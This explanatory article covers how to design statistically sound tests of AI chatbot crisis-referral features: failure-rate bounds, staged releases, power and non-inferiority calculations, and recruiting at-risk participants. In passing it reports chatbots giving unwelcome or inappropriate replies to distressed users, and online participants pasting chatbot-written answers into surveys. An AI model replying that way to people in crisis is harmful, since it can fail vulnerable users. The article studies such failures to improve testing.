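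Some of the people who most need the feature have told nobody how serious their condition is. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious her condition was. If such users make up a fifth of those at risk, and the feature fails 10% of them but only 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate is 2.8%. A test with 299 recruited patients and no failures would not reveal this.

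Participants may also be calmer during a test than in a real crisis. The team still needs a separate sample from the general public to count mistaken referrals, though that sample is easy to recruit.

### Stopping early

People at risk are hard to recruit, so a test should use no more of them than necessary. A sequential design can reduce the number because the team checks the results as they come in and stops according to rules it set beforehand. If the test allows no failures, the team can stop at the first one without changing the result. When a feature fails 5% of users, the first failure occurs after 20 participants on average.

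Extending a test is riskier. A team might plan for 299 participants, see one failure and recruit another 174 to reach the 473 in the table. Both numbers are correct on their own, but the team has given itself two chances to pass, so a feature with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A valid two-stage rule needs more participants at each stage. For example, the feature passes if there are no failures among the first 350 people. If there is exactly one, the team continues to a total of 514 people, and the feature passes if there are no more failures. This keeps the chance of passing a feature that fails 1% of users just below 5%. A feature that fails 0.1% of users passes 91% of the time, after fewer than 400 participants on average. The drawbacks are that the test may need more participants in the worst case and the team has to keep the design frozen for longer.

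### Testing on past conversations

A company that already has millions of conversations can search them for rare cases. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Earlier models had written the replies in the first half of each conversation, sometimes badly, so Anthropic treats this as a test of whether a model can recover. It doesn't measure how often a conversation goes well from the start.

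Past conversations are best for testing detection, because once the new model replies differently, the user's recorded next message may no longer fit.

If reviewers label only the messages that the classifier flagged, they learn how many flags were correct but nothing about the cases it missed. To find those, they must read unflagged messages, of which fewer than one in 2,000 is relevant. A second, more sensitive classifier can narrow the search, but reviewers will then overlook whatever both classifiers miss. Simulated users can produce as many rare cases as the team wants, but in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians gave the simulations mixed ratings for realism.

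### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the feature to a small share of its users, monitors the results and expands only if they are good. For a product with a billion weekly users, 1% is 10 million people. At OpenAI's rate, about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in the first week. If the feature failed none of those 15,000, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.02%, far lower than a study with recruited participants could achieve.

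In a staged release, however, the failures affect real people in danger. If the true failure rate is 1%, the feature fails about 150 of them in that first week, before anyone has decided whether to continue. A staged release therefore makes sense only after a smaller study has ruled out common failures.

Monitoring also misses some failures. If it detects only half of them, a week with no detected failures among 15,000 people at risk supports a bound of 0.04% instead of 0.02%. If the company counts people at risk with the same classifier that triggers the referral, the people the classifier misses won't appear in the data. And a company can usually see whether someone tapped a helpline number, but not whether they spoke to anyone.

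OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a disparity between tests with simulated users and online experiments. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in the online experiments. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity. The simulations may have exaggerated a problem that real users rarely encounter, or the online experiments may have missed a real one. Even an experiment that gave the new model to 100,000 users would include only about 150 people at risk in a week. If the failure rate among them doubled from 1% to 2%, expected failures would rise from 1.5 to 3, a difference that chance could easily hide.

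Data collected after release can at least show what users do after a safety feature appears. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

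The same article reports a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which set up more than a dozen teen accounts. ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A dozen accounts are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they can refute one. If alerts failed 1% of the time, independently for each account, several failures would be extremely unlikely. OpenAI said that linking parent and teen accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have taken place before the controls were active. If so, many of the failures would share one cause instead of being independent, and the accounts would count as little more than one observation. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced timely alerts.

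### Multiplying by a billion

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If we round that to a billion, 0.15% of users is 1.5 million people a week. A safety system that fails 1% of them fails 15,000 people. A failure rate of 0.1% would affect 1,500 people, and a rate of 0.01% would affect 150.

These numbers show what a given failure rate would mean, but not every test produces a rate that teams can use this way. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. It would be wrong to multiply the remaining 1% by 1.5 million people, because it is a share of responses, not people, and OpenAI states that it builds such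 tests from difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent average use.

To show before release that a feature fails fewer than ten people a week, a team would need to show that its failure rate is below 10 in 1.5 million. That takes about 450,000 at-risk participants and no failures, which is nearly a third of all the people who show such signs in a week. Kaur makes the same point about automated tests. If one possible harm rate is twice another and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials with no harm observed can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

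Deaths are even harder to study. They may come weeks after a conversation, and some users would have died without ever using a chatbot, so counting deaths among participants would not show which ones the assistant caused. A study of 299 people at risk can support the claim that fewer than 1% of similar people leave the referral unread, but it cannot show whether the assistant contributes to one death per million users, which would be a thousand deaths among a billion users.

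## How many participants compare two versions or show no harm

A company that rewords its crisis referral can run a randomised trial of the old version, A, against the new one, B, and compare the share of each group who use the helpline. The shares will differ a little by chance, so the team has to choose three numbers before it recruits anyone.

The significance level, α (alpha), is the chance that the trial finds a difference when the two versions are equally good. Researchers usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the chance that the trial detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists, and the usual target is 80%. The last number is the size used for power, which is the smallest difference worth detecting. It depends on what matters to users, so it can't be calculated from a formula.

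Suppose that 60% of people who are shown version A use the helpline, and that the team wants to detect a rise to 70%. These percentages are a fresh assumption, separate from the invented chain in the first section, where only 28% of people shown the referral contacted the helpline. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.60 and 0.70. For a significance level of 5%, counting differences in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power z₂ is 0.84, and for 95% power it is 1.645. At 80% power, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, which rounds up to 354 people per group.

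With 354 people in each group, the observed difference has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 3.6 percentage points. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points. If B really adds 10 points, the observed difference will exceed 7 points in 80% of such trials.

| What the team wants to show, if 60% use the helpline with version A | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
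|---|---|---|
| B is better, if it raises use to 70% | 354 | 585 |
| B is better, if it raises use to 65% | 1,468 | 2,431 |
| B is less than 5 points worse, if the two are equal | 1,507 | 2,495 |
| B is within 5 points of A in either direction, if the two are equal | 2,018 | 2,951 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. These sample sizes include only people who finish, with one result per person, so a team that collects several conversations from each participant has to allow for the design effect. Dropout also has to be added. In the Dutch helpline trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues expected about 10% of participants to drop out, but 37% did. At that rate, a team that needs 708 people at the end has to start with about 1,120.

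### Guessing the result in advance

To use the formula, researchers have to guess the two shares before the trial measures them, and a bad guess can ruin the trial. Van der Burgt and colleagues took theirs from the Koko trial, assuming that 39% of people would contact the helpline after the plain text and 49% after the tailored one. With those shares, the formula gives 766 people in total, close to the 775 in their protocol.

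The tailored text did slightly worse than the plain text, so the assumed gain of 10 points was far too optimistic. Effects taken from a single earlier study are often too large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that effects in repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large as in the originals. If the tailored text had added 5 points, a trial of the planned size would have had only a 29% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting it with 80% power would have required about 1,520 people per group.

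The number of participants needed also depends on the assumed base rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is an uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI system increases what people can do beyond what ordinary tools allow. The team gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of biology laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and half could use only the internet. The team planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did. With so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

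A small pilot can show that a guess about the base rate was wrong, but it doesn't estimate the new version's effect reliably, because small groups can differ a lot by chance. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned for a 25% reduction in a chatbot's persuasiveness and states that this number had no scientific justification. A company testing a crisis referral can justify its choice a little better, because it can work out how many people a given difference would affect.

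General-purpose defaults are less useful. If no earlier results exist, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Starting from 60%, that is a rise to between 74% and 78%. The paper calls this conservative, but it would be optimistic for a reworded message.

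Some trials can use fewer participants by measuring people beforehand. The political bias study assumed that earlier measurements would explain half the variation in its outcome, which would halve the sample it needed. The method suits attitudes because researchers can ask about them twice. It helps less with helpline use, since most participants will have no comparable earlier behaviour to measure.

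### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose version B is harmful and lowers helpline use from 60% to 55%. A trial with 354 people per group would find no significant difference 73% of the time. With 50 people per group, this rises to about 92%. A company that treats such a result as proof of safety is therefore more likely to pass a harmful version if it runs a smaller trial.

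A confidence interval is the range of true differences compatible with a trial's data, and the trial rules out differences outside that range. In the trial by Van der Burgt and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the tailored text runs from about 9 points worse than the plain text to 4 points better. The trial therefore ruled out the 10-point gain it was designed to detect, but not a 5-point loss.

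Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference. Their interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut completion by about three quarters or more than doubled it. They also measured how far participants got, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Measuring partial progress can help detect an effect when few participants finish, but the effect may not extend to the final outcome. For example, more people may read a referral without any increase in calls.

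### Showing that a version is not worse

A non-inferiority trial requires evidence that version B is not unacceptably worse than version A. The team sets in advance the largest loss it would accept, called the margin. B passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (B minus A) lies above that loss. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes and one from −9 to +4 fails. A small trial produces a wide interval, so B will usually fail even if it is just as good as A.

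For a base rate of 60%, the sample size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05²

or 1,507 people per group. This gives a version that is exactly as good as A an 80% chance of passing. A version that is exactly 5 points worse has only a 2.5% chance. If the team expects B to be 2 points better than A, 762 people per group are enough for the same margin, but if B is really 2 points worse, it takes 4,218 to show that the loss is less than 5.

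An equivalence trial has a margin on both sides, so it must show that B is neither much worse nor much better than A. In the example, this takes 2,018 people per group. A team could use one to show that a cheaper classifier leaves users' behaviour largely unchanged. For most safety features, a non-inferiority trial is more suitable because the team doesn't need to rule out a large improvement, such as a new referral working much better than the old one.

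The margin is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one. If an assistant showed its referral to 1.5 million people a week, a loss of 5 percentage points would mean 75,000 fewer people using the helpline each week. A margin of 1 point would limit that to 15,000, but the trial would need about 37,700 people per group. If a company compares each version only with the one before it, four updates that each lose slightly less than 5 points could all pass, while helpline use falls from 60% to nearly 40%. Comparing each update with the best earlier version prevents this.

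Carelessness is particularly dangerous in non-inferiority trials because many mistakes make the groups look more alike. If people assigned to B sometimes see A, the observed difference shrinks and B is more likely to pass. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends analysing everyone in their assigned group, then separately estimating the effect on those who received the treatment. A non-inferiority claim is more convincing if both analyses support it.

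The same method can test for distress among people who see a referral by mistake. Suppose 2% of similar people report distress without seeing a referral, and the team wants to rule out a rise to 3%. The team would need about 3,080 people per group, assuming the referral causes no distress.

### Which mistake costs more

A trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect and a 20% chance of missing the effect it was designed to find. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that this balance is wrong for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary delay or restriction, while a missed danger could contribute to a catastrophe. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and equivalence tests for results that are not significant.

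Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes 585 participants per group at 95% power, compared with 354 at 80% power. A team that can recruit only 354 per group could still reach 95% power by accepting more false alarms. It would need a significance level of about 25%, which means about one in four harmless changes would raise an alarm.

The smallest effect of concern has a much larger influence on the sample size needed. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase in performance as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes 53 people per group, while detecting a doubling takes 526. The trial by Hong and colleagues was therefore large enough to test for a fivefold increase, and its interval rules one out, but the trial was far too small to rule out a doubling. A fivefold threshold would be useless for crisis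 referrals, where much smaller changes matter.

Vaccaro and colleagues also warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a study with ten outcomes would test each at 0.5% instead of 5%. With 354 people per group, this lowers the power for each outcome from 80% to 50%. They suggest reporting results with and without the correction.

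*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, used in a study for Amazon with 527 participants. The study tested whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An improvement counted as material only if it remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they revised an existing one. Each condition reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. The improvement in the radiological domain still met all three conditions, and Amazon changed the model before wider release.

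*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* seems to contradict Vaccaro and colleagues. It recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. At this level, detecting the 10-point improvement with 80% power takes 600 participants per group instead of 354, and with 95% power it takes 892.

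The two recommendations conflict in a trial that looks for harm, because a stricter significance level makes harm harder to detect. They are compatible in a non-inferiority trial, where a false positive means passing a version that is worse by the full margin, so a stricter level protects users. Low power mainly hurts the company, because its good version may fail the trial. The company also pays for the trial, so it has an incentive to make it large enough. This is a strong reason to prefer non-inferiority trials for release decisions.

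### The case against a fixed sample size

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues reject power calculations for uplift studies. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to complete a routine task with bacteria, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet-only group completed it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

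With five people per group, even a difference of three successes to none would not be statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a formal test doesn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the system and where they go wrong. In preparatory sessions, for example, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Researchers could not have identified that problem, or learned how to fix it, from a success rate.

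This argument is good for formative tests but weaker for release decisions, and Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves say that uplift studies are not currently used to give a single go/no-go answer. Variation between people is also a reason to recruit more participants, and random assignment deals with it without requiring everyone to be alike.

They do offer a rule of thumb for the size of the group with AI access. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur 1% of the time. But by the discovery formula, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success.

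### Writing the plan and the report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to register their plan publicly before collecting data. The plan should name one primary outcome, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the rules for excluding participants. Without a named primary outcome, a team that measures ten outcomes can pick the one that looks best. Researchers should also record the exact version of the model, collect baseline information before assigning people to groups, and report all harms in both groups, including those that are not significant.

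The primary outcome should be as close as possible to the behaviour that matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counted participants as having signed a petition only if they completed every step. A crisis trial could likewise count completed contacts with the helpline instead of taps on its number, if the helpline can confirm the contacts without identifying callers.

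Testing whether a feature works better for one group than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it works overall. If half the participants are teenagers and half are adults, each group's effect is estimated from half the sample, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. To detect a 10-point difference between the two effects, the team would need about 1,416 people per version, compared with the 354 needed to detect a 10-point effect overall. For a 5-point difference, it would need more than 5,000 per version.

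*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) planned for this kind of comparison. It examined how people react to political messages from a human or an AI, and whether the reaction depends on the message being persuasive or merely informative. In a simulation with 1,800 participants, power was almost 100% for each of the two main effects and 90% for their interaction. A team that can't recruit that many participants should say that its subgroup results are exploratory.

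Under the recommendations, the abstract should also state whether the trial tested for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and report the result using a model sentence. Here is an invented example: "Among adults with recent suicidal thoughts, assignment to version B changed helpline use by +4 points (95% confidence interval −1 to +9), compared with version A, over two weeks." With a 5-point margin, this result shows that B is not materially worse, but not that it is better. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 recommendations improves research, though most come from fields with long experience of trials.

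### What recent studies could detect

Most studies with users are much smaller than these calculations require. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a review of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people and three quarters had 46 or fewer. If 20 people are split into two equal groups, and six people in one group use the helpline while all ten in the other do, the difference is not statistically significant.

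Uplift studies by AI companies have often been small too. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations. Four do not report a sample size, and the largest of the other five had 100 participants. By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and academic researchers, had about 77,000.

To compare these studies, the last column of the table gives the smallest rise from 60% that the crisis trial could detect with groups of the same size, at 80% power and a 5% significance level. The studies themselves measured other outcomes, and some used more sensitive methods.

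| Study | Participants | People per group | Smallest detectable rise from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | 5 | None |
| Anthropic study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues | 24 | 8 | None |
| OpenAI study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues | 100 | 25 | Over 30 points |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 76 or 77 | 20 points |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | In each domain, 35–49 with AI from the start and 85–92 without | 21–23 points |
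| Van der Burgt and colleagues | 772 who finished | 369 and 403 | 10 points |
| *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* | 1,800 | 450 | 9 points |
| *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* | 2,000 planned | 500 | 8 points |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | About 77,000 | 38,500 if split in two | 1 point |

"None" means that even if everyone shown version B used the helpline, the trial would usually miss the difference. A study can also have more participants without being more sensitive. The Amazon study had more than three times as many people as the laboratory trial, but it divided them among four domains and three groups, so each comparison was no more sensitive.

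McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommend that uplift studies state what they do and do not have the power to show. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people's values, is a good example. It had only 50 people in each of four groups, but it reports the smallest effect it could have detected next to every non-significant result. Readers can then see whether the study ruled out an important effect or was too small to find one.

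The studies differ in size partly because each participant takes a different amount of time and effort. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours of laboratory time for each person, while a persuasion experiment needs only a short online conversation. A trial of a crisis referral can also be short, so most of the effort goes into finding and protecting the participants.

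## Recruiting participants and staging the test

A team testing a crisis referral can recruit people who have had suicidal thoughts recently, people who had them in the past, trained actors, or paid online participants who imagine the situation. The choice determines which steps of the referral the team can test. Any of these groups can show whether people misread a banner, but only participants who need help can show whether people decide against asking for it.

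| Participants | Disclosure | Motivation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with recent suicidal thoughts | Their own words, though they may hold back if someone is watching | Their actual reasons for accepting or refusing help | Real use of a helpline, if the team follows them for weeks |
| People with past experience | How they remember putting it | Remembered reasons, which time may have changed | Whether they can find and use the referral, but not whether they would have used it then |
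| Trained actors | Whether the system detects scripted disclosures and hints | Nothing | Whether the links and numbers work |
| Paid online participants with a scenario | How people reword a scenario | Very little | Whether they notice and understand the referral, but not whether they would call |

People in the first row are easier to find than a team might expect. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, recruited 1,274 US adults through Prolific and CloudResearch, two companies that supply paid research participants, to try a wellness chatbot called Sona. Participants reported on a questionnaire how often in the past two weeks they had thought of hurting themselves or that they would be better off dead. In the first round, 13% reported such thoughts. The second round admitted only people with symptoms of depression or anxiety,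 and 20.5% of them did. At these rates, a team would have to screen about 1,500 to 2,300 people to find 299. But the question is broad, and of the 22 people in the first round who then answered a clinician's questions, 15 denied both recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt.

People who have been through a crisis are at less risk in a session than people in one now, and they can often explain what put them off asking for help, so they suit formative tests. However, this group includes only people who got through their crisis, and they may judge a referral more kindly now than they would have at the time.

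Actors are useful because they can play the same persona again after each repair to the system. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy*, two actors played family caregivers from four personas while researchers with clinical experience secretly typed the chatbot's replies. But actors only try what somebody has thought of. In *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), testers played 42 personas before a trial of the chatbot Woebot, and none got it to break its safety rules. None of the 2,207 replies it generated for real participants broke them either, but four were unwelcome. One participant mentioned only being hungover, and the chatbot answered that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

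### When a proxy is defensible

A proxy participant stands in for an intended user whom the team can't recruit. The FDA generally discourages using proxies in validation tests. *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing* (Min, 2025) advises device makers to show that the real users are rare or too ill to take part, that recruiters tried several firms, regions and patient groups, and that the proxies resemble the real users in ways that affect how they use the device. Patients with a common lung disease might stand in for patients of the same age with a rare one, since both groups live with breathlessness and oxygen therapy.

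For a crisis referral, the first two arguments are hard to make about US adults, because Glasner and colleagues found 214 with at least some suicidal thoughts in two rounds of recruitment. Min also suggests arguing that a proxy could become an intended user. For example, any teenager could develop diabetes. People without suicidal thoughts could also develop them, but they like handoffs more than people at risk do, so they are poor proxies for testing whether people accept the referral. They are reasonable proxies for testing whether the banner looks like an advertisement or the button is too small, although distress may make even these problems worse.

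Min's best suggestion is to compare proxies with real users in a formative test. With groups as small as five, agreement between proxies and real users justifies using proxies only to find problems, not to estimate a success rate.

### Running the session

Once the team has defined its user groups, it has to decide whom to screen out. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had a suicidal plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. This protects the people at greatest risk, but the results then don't apply to them. A compromise is to admit people with suicidal thoughts and refer those with a current plan or intent straight to a clinician. The team should screen people some days before the session, as part of a wider health questionnaire, because someone who has just answered five questions about suicide will guess what the test is about.

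The briefing should explain the risks and the monitoring without teaching people how to use the feature. The FDA wants participants to get only the training that real users would get, which for a chatbot usually means none. If the team wants to conceal which feature it is testing, it needs an ethics committee's agreement and must tell participants afterwards.

Participants with a real need can talk about their own concerns in natural wording, but they may not disclose anything. Giving participants a scenario guarantees a disclosure but makes the test less realistic. The scenario should describe a situation without suggesting what to say, because participants will copy any wording it supplies. FDA also asks for realistic surroundings, including distractions and poor light where they matter. If a test includes a telephone helpline, the person answering should not be in the room. Participants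 playing a scenario should reach a test line so that they don't occupy real counsellors, but participants with a real need must get the real number.

The team has to define success for each task before the first session. Observers then record failures and what FDA calls close calls, where someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. For example, a participant might scroll past the banner, get stuck and scroll back. FDA advises against timing tasks unless speed matters medically.

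The interview follows the task and begins with open, neutral questions such as "Was anything confusing?" before turning to each problem the observers saw. It can also uncover misunderstandings that participants' behaviour doesn't reveal. For example, a participant may have read the referral without difficulty but believe that tapping the button sends the police.

Each failure then needs to be traced to a point in the chain and a cause. The system may have missed the disclosure or failed to show the referral. The user may have overlooked or misunderstood the referral, decided against using it, or tried the number and got no answer. Some failures come from the test itself, such as a frozen video call. The FDA prefers fixes that change the design, followed by protective measures such as alerts, and then instructions and training, because people forget what they were told. A button that connects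 the user directly is therefore a better fix than a sentence explaining how to call.

The FDA lets a device maker retest only the parts that a repair affected. That works for a new button, but a change to the model's instructions can alter any reply, so it calls for retesting the whole conversation.

### Distorted results

People who act out a crisis face no real consequences whether they call a helpline or ignore it. Signs of role-play in the data include messages that repeat the scenario's phrases and a success rate close to 100%. Many Koko users who were unlikely to use crisis services said one reason was that they did not want the police called, so if nobody in a scenario test mentions the police, the participants are probably not imagining the situation very deeply.

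Participants who know that someone is watching may disclose less. Sona's users learned before the questionnaire that a clinician might call them, and Glasner and colleagues suspect that some therefore hid their thoughts or avoided the call. A team can check for this by comparing people's answers to an earlier, private questionnaire with what they tell the chatbot. A gap suggests that someone held back but doesn't prove it, since they may have had suicidal thoughts last week and none today.

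A team can see how many participants dropped out and calculate how much their absence could affect the result. In Sona's first round, 81 people reported suicidal thoughts. After 30 days, 47 of them answered again, and 22 of those 47 (47%) no longer reported any. The figure would be 27% if none of the 34 missing people had improved, and 69% if all of them had. A team comparing two versions should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other.

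Users' opinions can also hide failures. The FDA warns that a user may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted, and several found the contact reassuring. But clinicians reached only 31% of the people who triggered an alert in the first round and 42% in the second, and the interviews couldn't include those they didn't reach. Stated intentions are also unreliable, because people often fail to do what they say they would.

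### Answers written by AI

Some online participants now paste in answers from a chatbot. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short privacy survey in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from three Prolific studies run between May and July 2025. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later Prolific-funded preprint that looked for surveys completed entirely by software.

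| Study | What it counted | Prolific and similar panels | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 8% of 50 people | 83.7% of 49 people |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Text the person could not have typed | About 9% of 928 people | Not tested |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | Answers probably not written by a human | Under 1% of about 4,800 responses | About 16% of 400 responses |

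The figures are compatible because a participant can be human and still paste in a chatbot's answers. The preprint's low figure is harder to check. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could complete such surveys undetected, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector. All these figures may soon be out of date as software that can operate a web browser becomes more common.

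*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates that even a 9% rate of undetected cheating can shrink observed effects by 10% and raise the sample a study needs by up to 30%. The trial that needed 354 people per group would then need up to 460. The damage could be worse in a test of a chatbot, because a participant who pastes in another chatbot's messages becomes a simulated user without the team knowing.

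Pasted text is the clearest sign that participants are not writing their own answers. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied a survey question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once for every open question. On one open question, flagged answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". Completion time did not help identify flagged participants, who took longer if anything.

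Test scores are also an unreliable sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of flagged participants answered a comprehension question correctly, against 91% of the others, perhaps because the flagged participants clicked through the multiple-choice items carelessly. In the keystroke study, suspected cheaters outperformed everyone else. Neither study could confirm who had used AI.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, but the drop from four cases in 50 to none could be due to chance. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke data, which suggests that some people had switched off the survey's code. A team is better off avoiding Mechanical Turk, recording keystrokes with consent, and holding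 the most important sessions over live video.

### What staff had to do in the Therabot trial

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, gives an idea of how much work monitoring involves. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, giving 106 the chatbot and putting 104 on a waiting list. The chatbot prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Chatbot users' symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list.

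Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the safety procedure. When a classifier detected high-risk language, a flashing button offered to connect the user directly to a crisis line or the emergency services. The chatbot continued the conversation, even with users who refused other help, and a staff member called or texted them. Staff also reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct the bad ones. Participants had already received the replies by then, as National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* points out, so the review limited harm without preventing it.

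Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply for every 2,000 messages sent.

Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that the Therabot trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Safety concerns still arose, so a clinician needs to be available even when participants are screened. Because the trial tested Therabot together with its staff, the results don't show how safe the chatbot would be alone. The same problem affects any crisis test in which a clinician steps in before the referral has had a chance to work.

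Such detailed monitoring is unusual. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots and found that only two reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what counted as an adverse event.

### Safeguards for participants

An ethics committee should review the plan before recruitment starts. The committee for the Sona study exempted it from full review as research on a "benign wellness tool", although more than a quarter of participants in the second round later triggered a risk alert. A test designed to elicit suicidal disclosures is unlikely to qualify for the same exemption. For teenagers, a committee will usually also want a parent's permission, which may exclude those who hide their thoughts from their parents.

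A line in the terms of service is not enough for consent. Several of Sona's interviewees were surprised when a clinician called, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, and another was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to a stranger who had phoned without warning.

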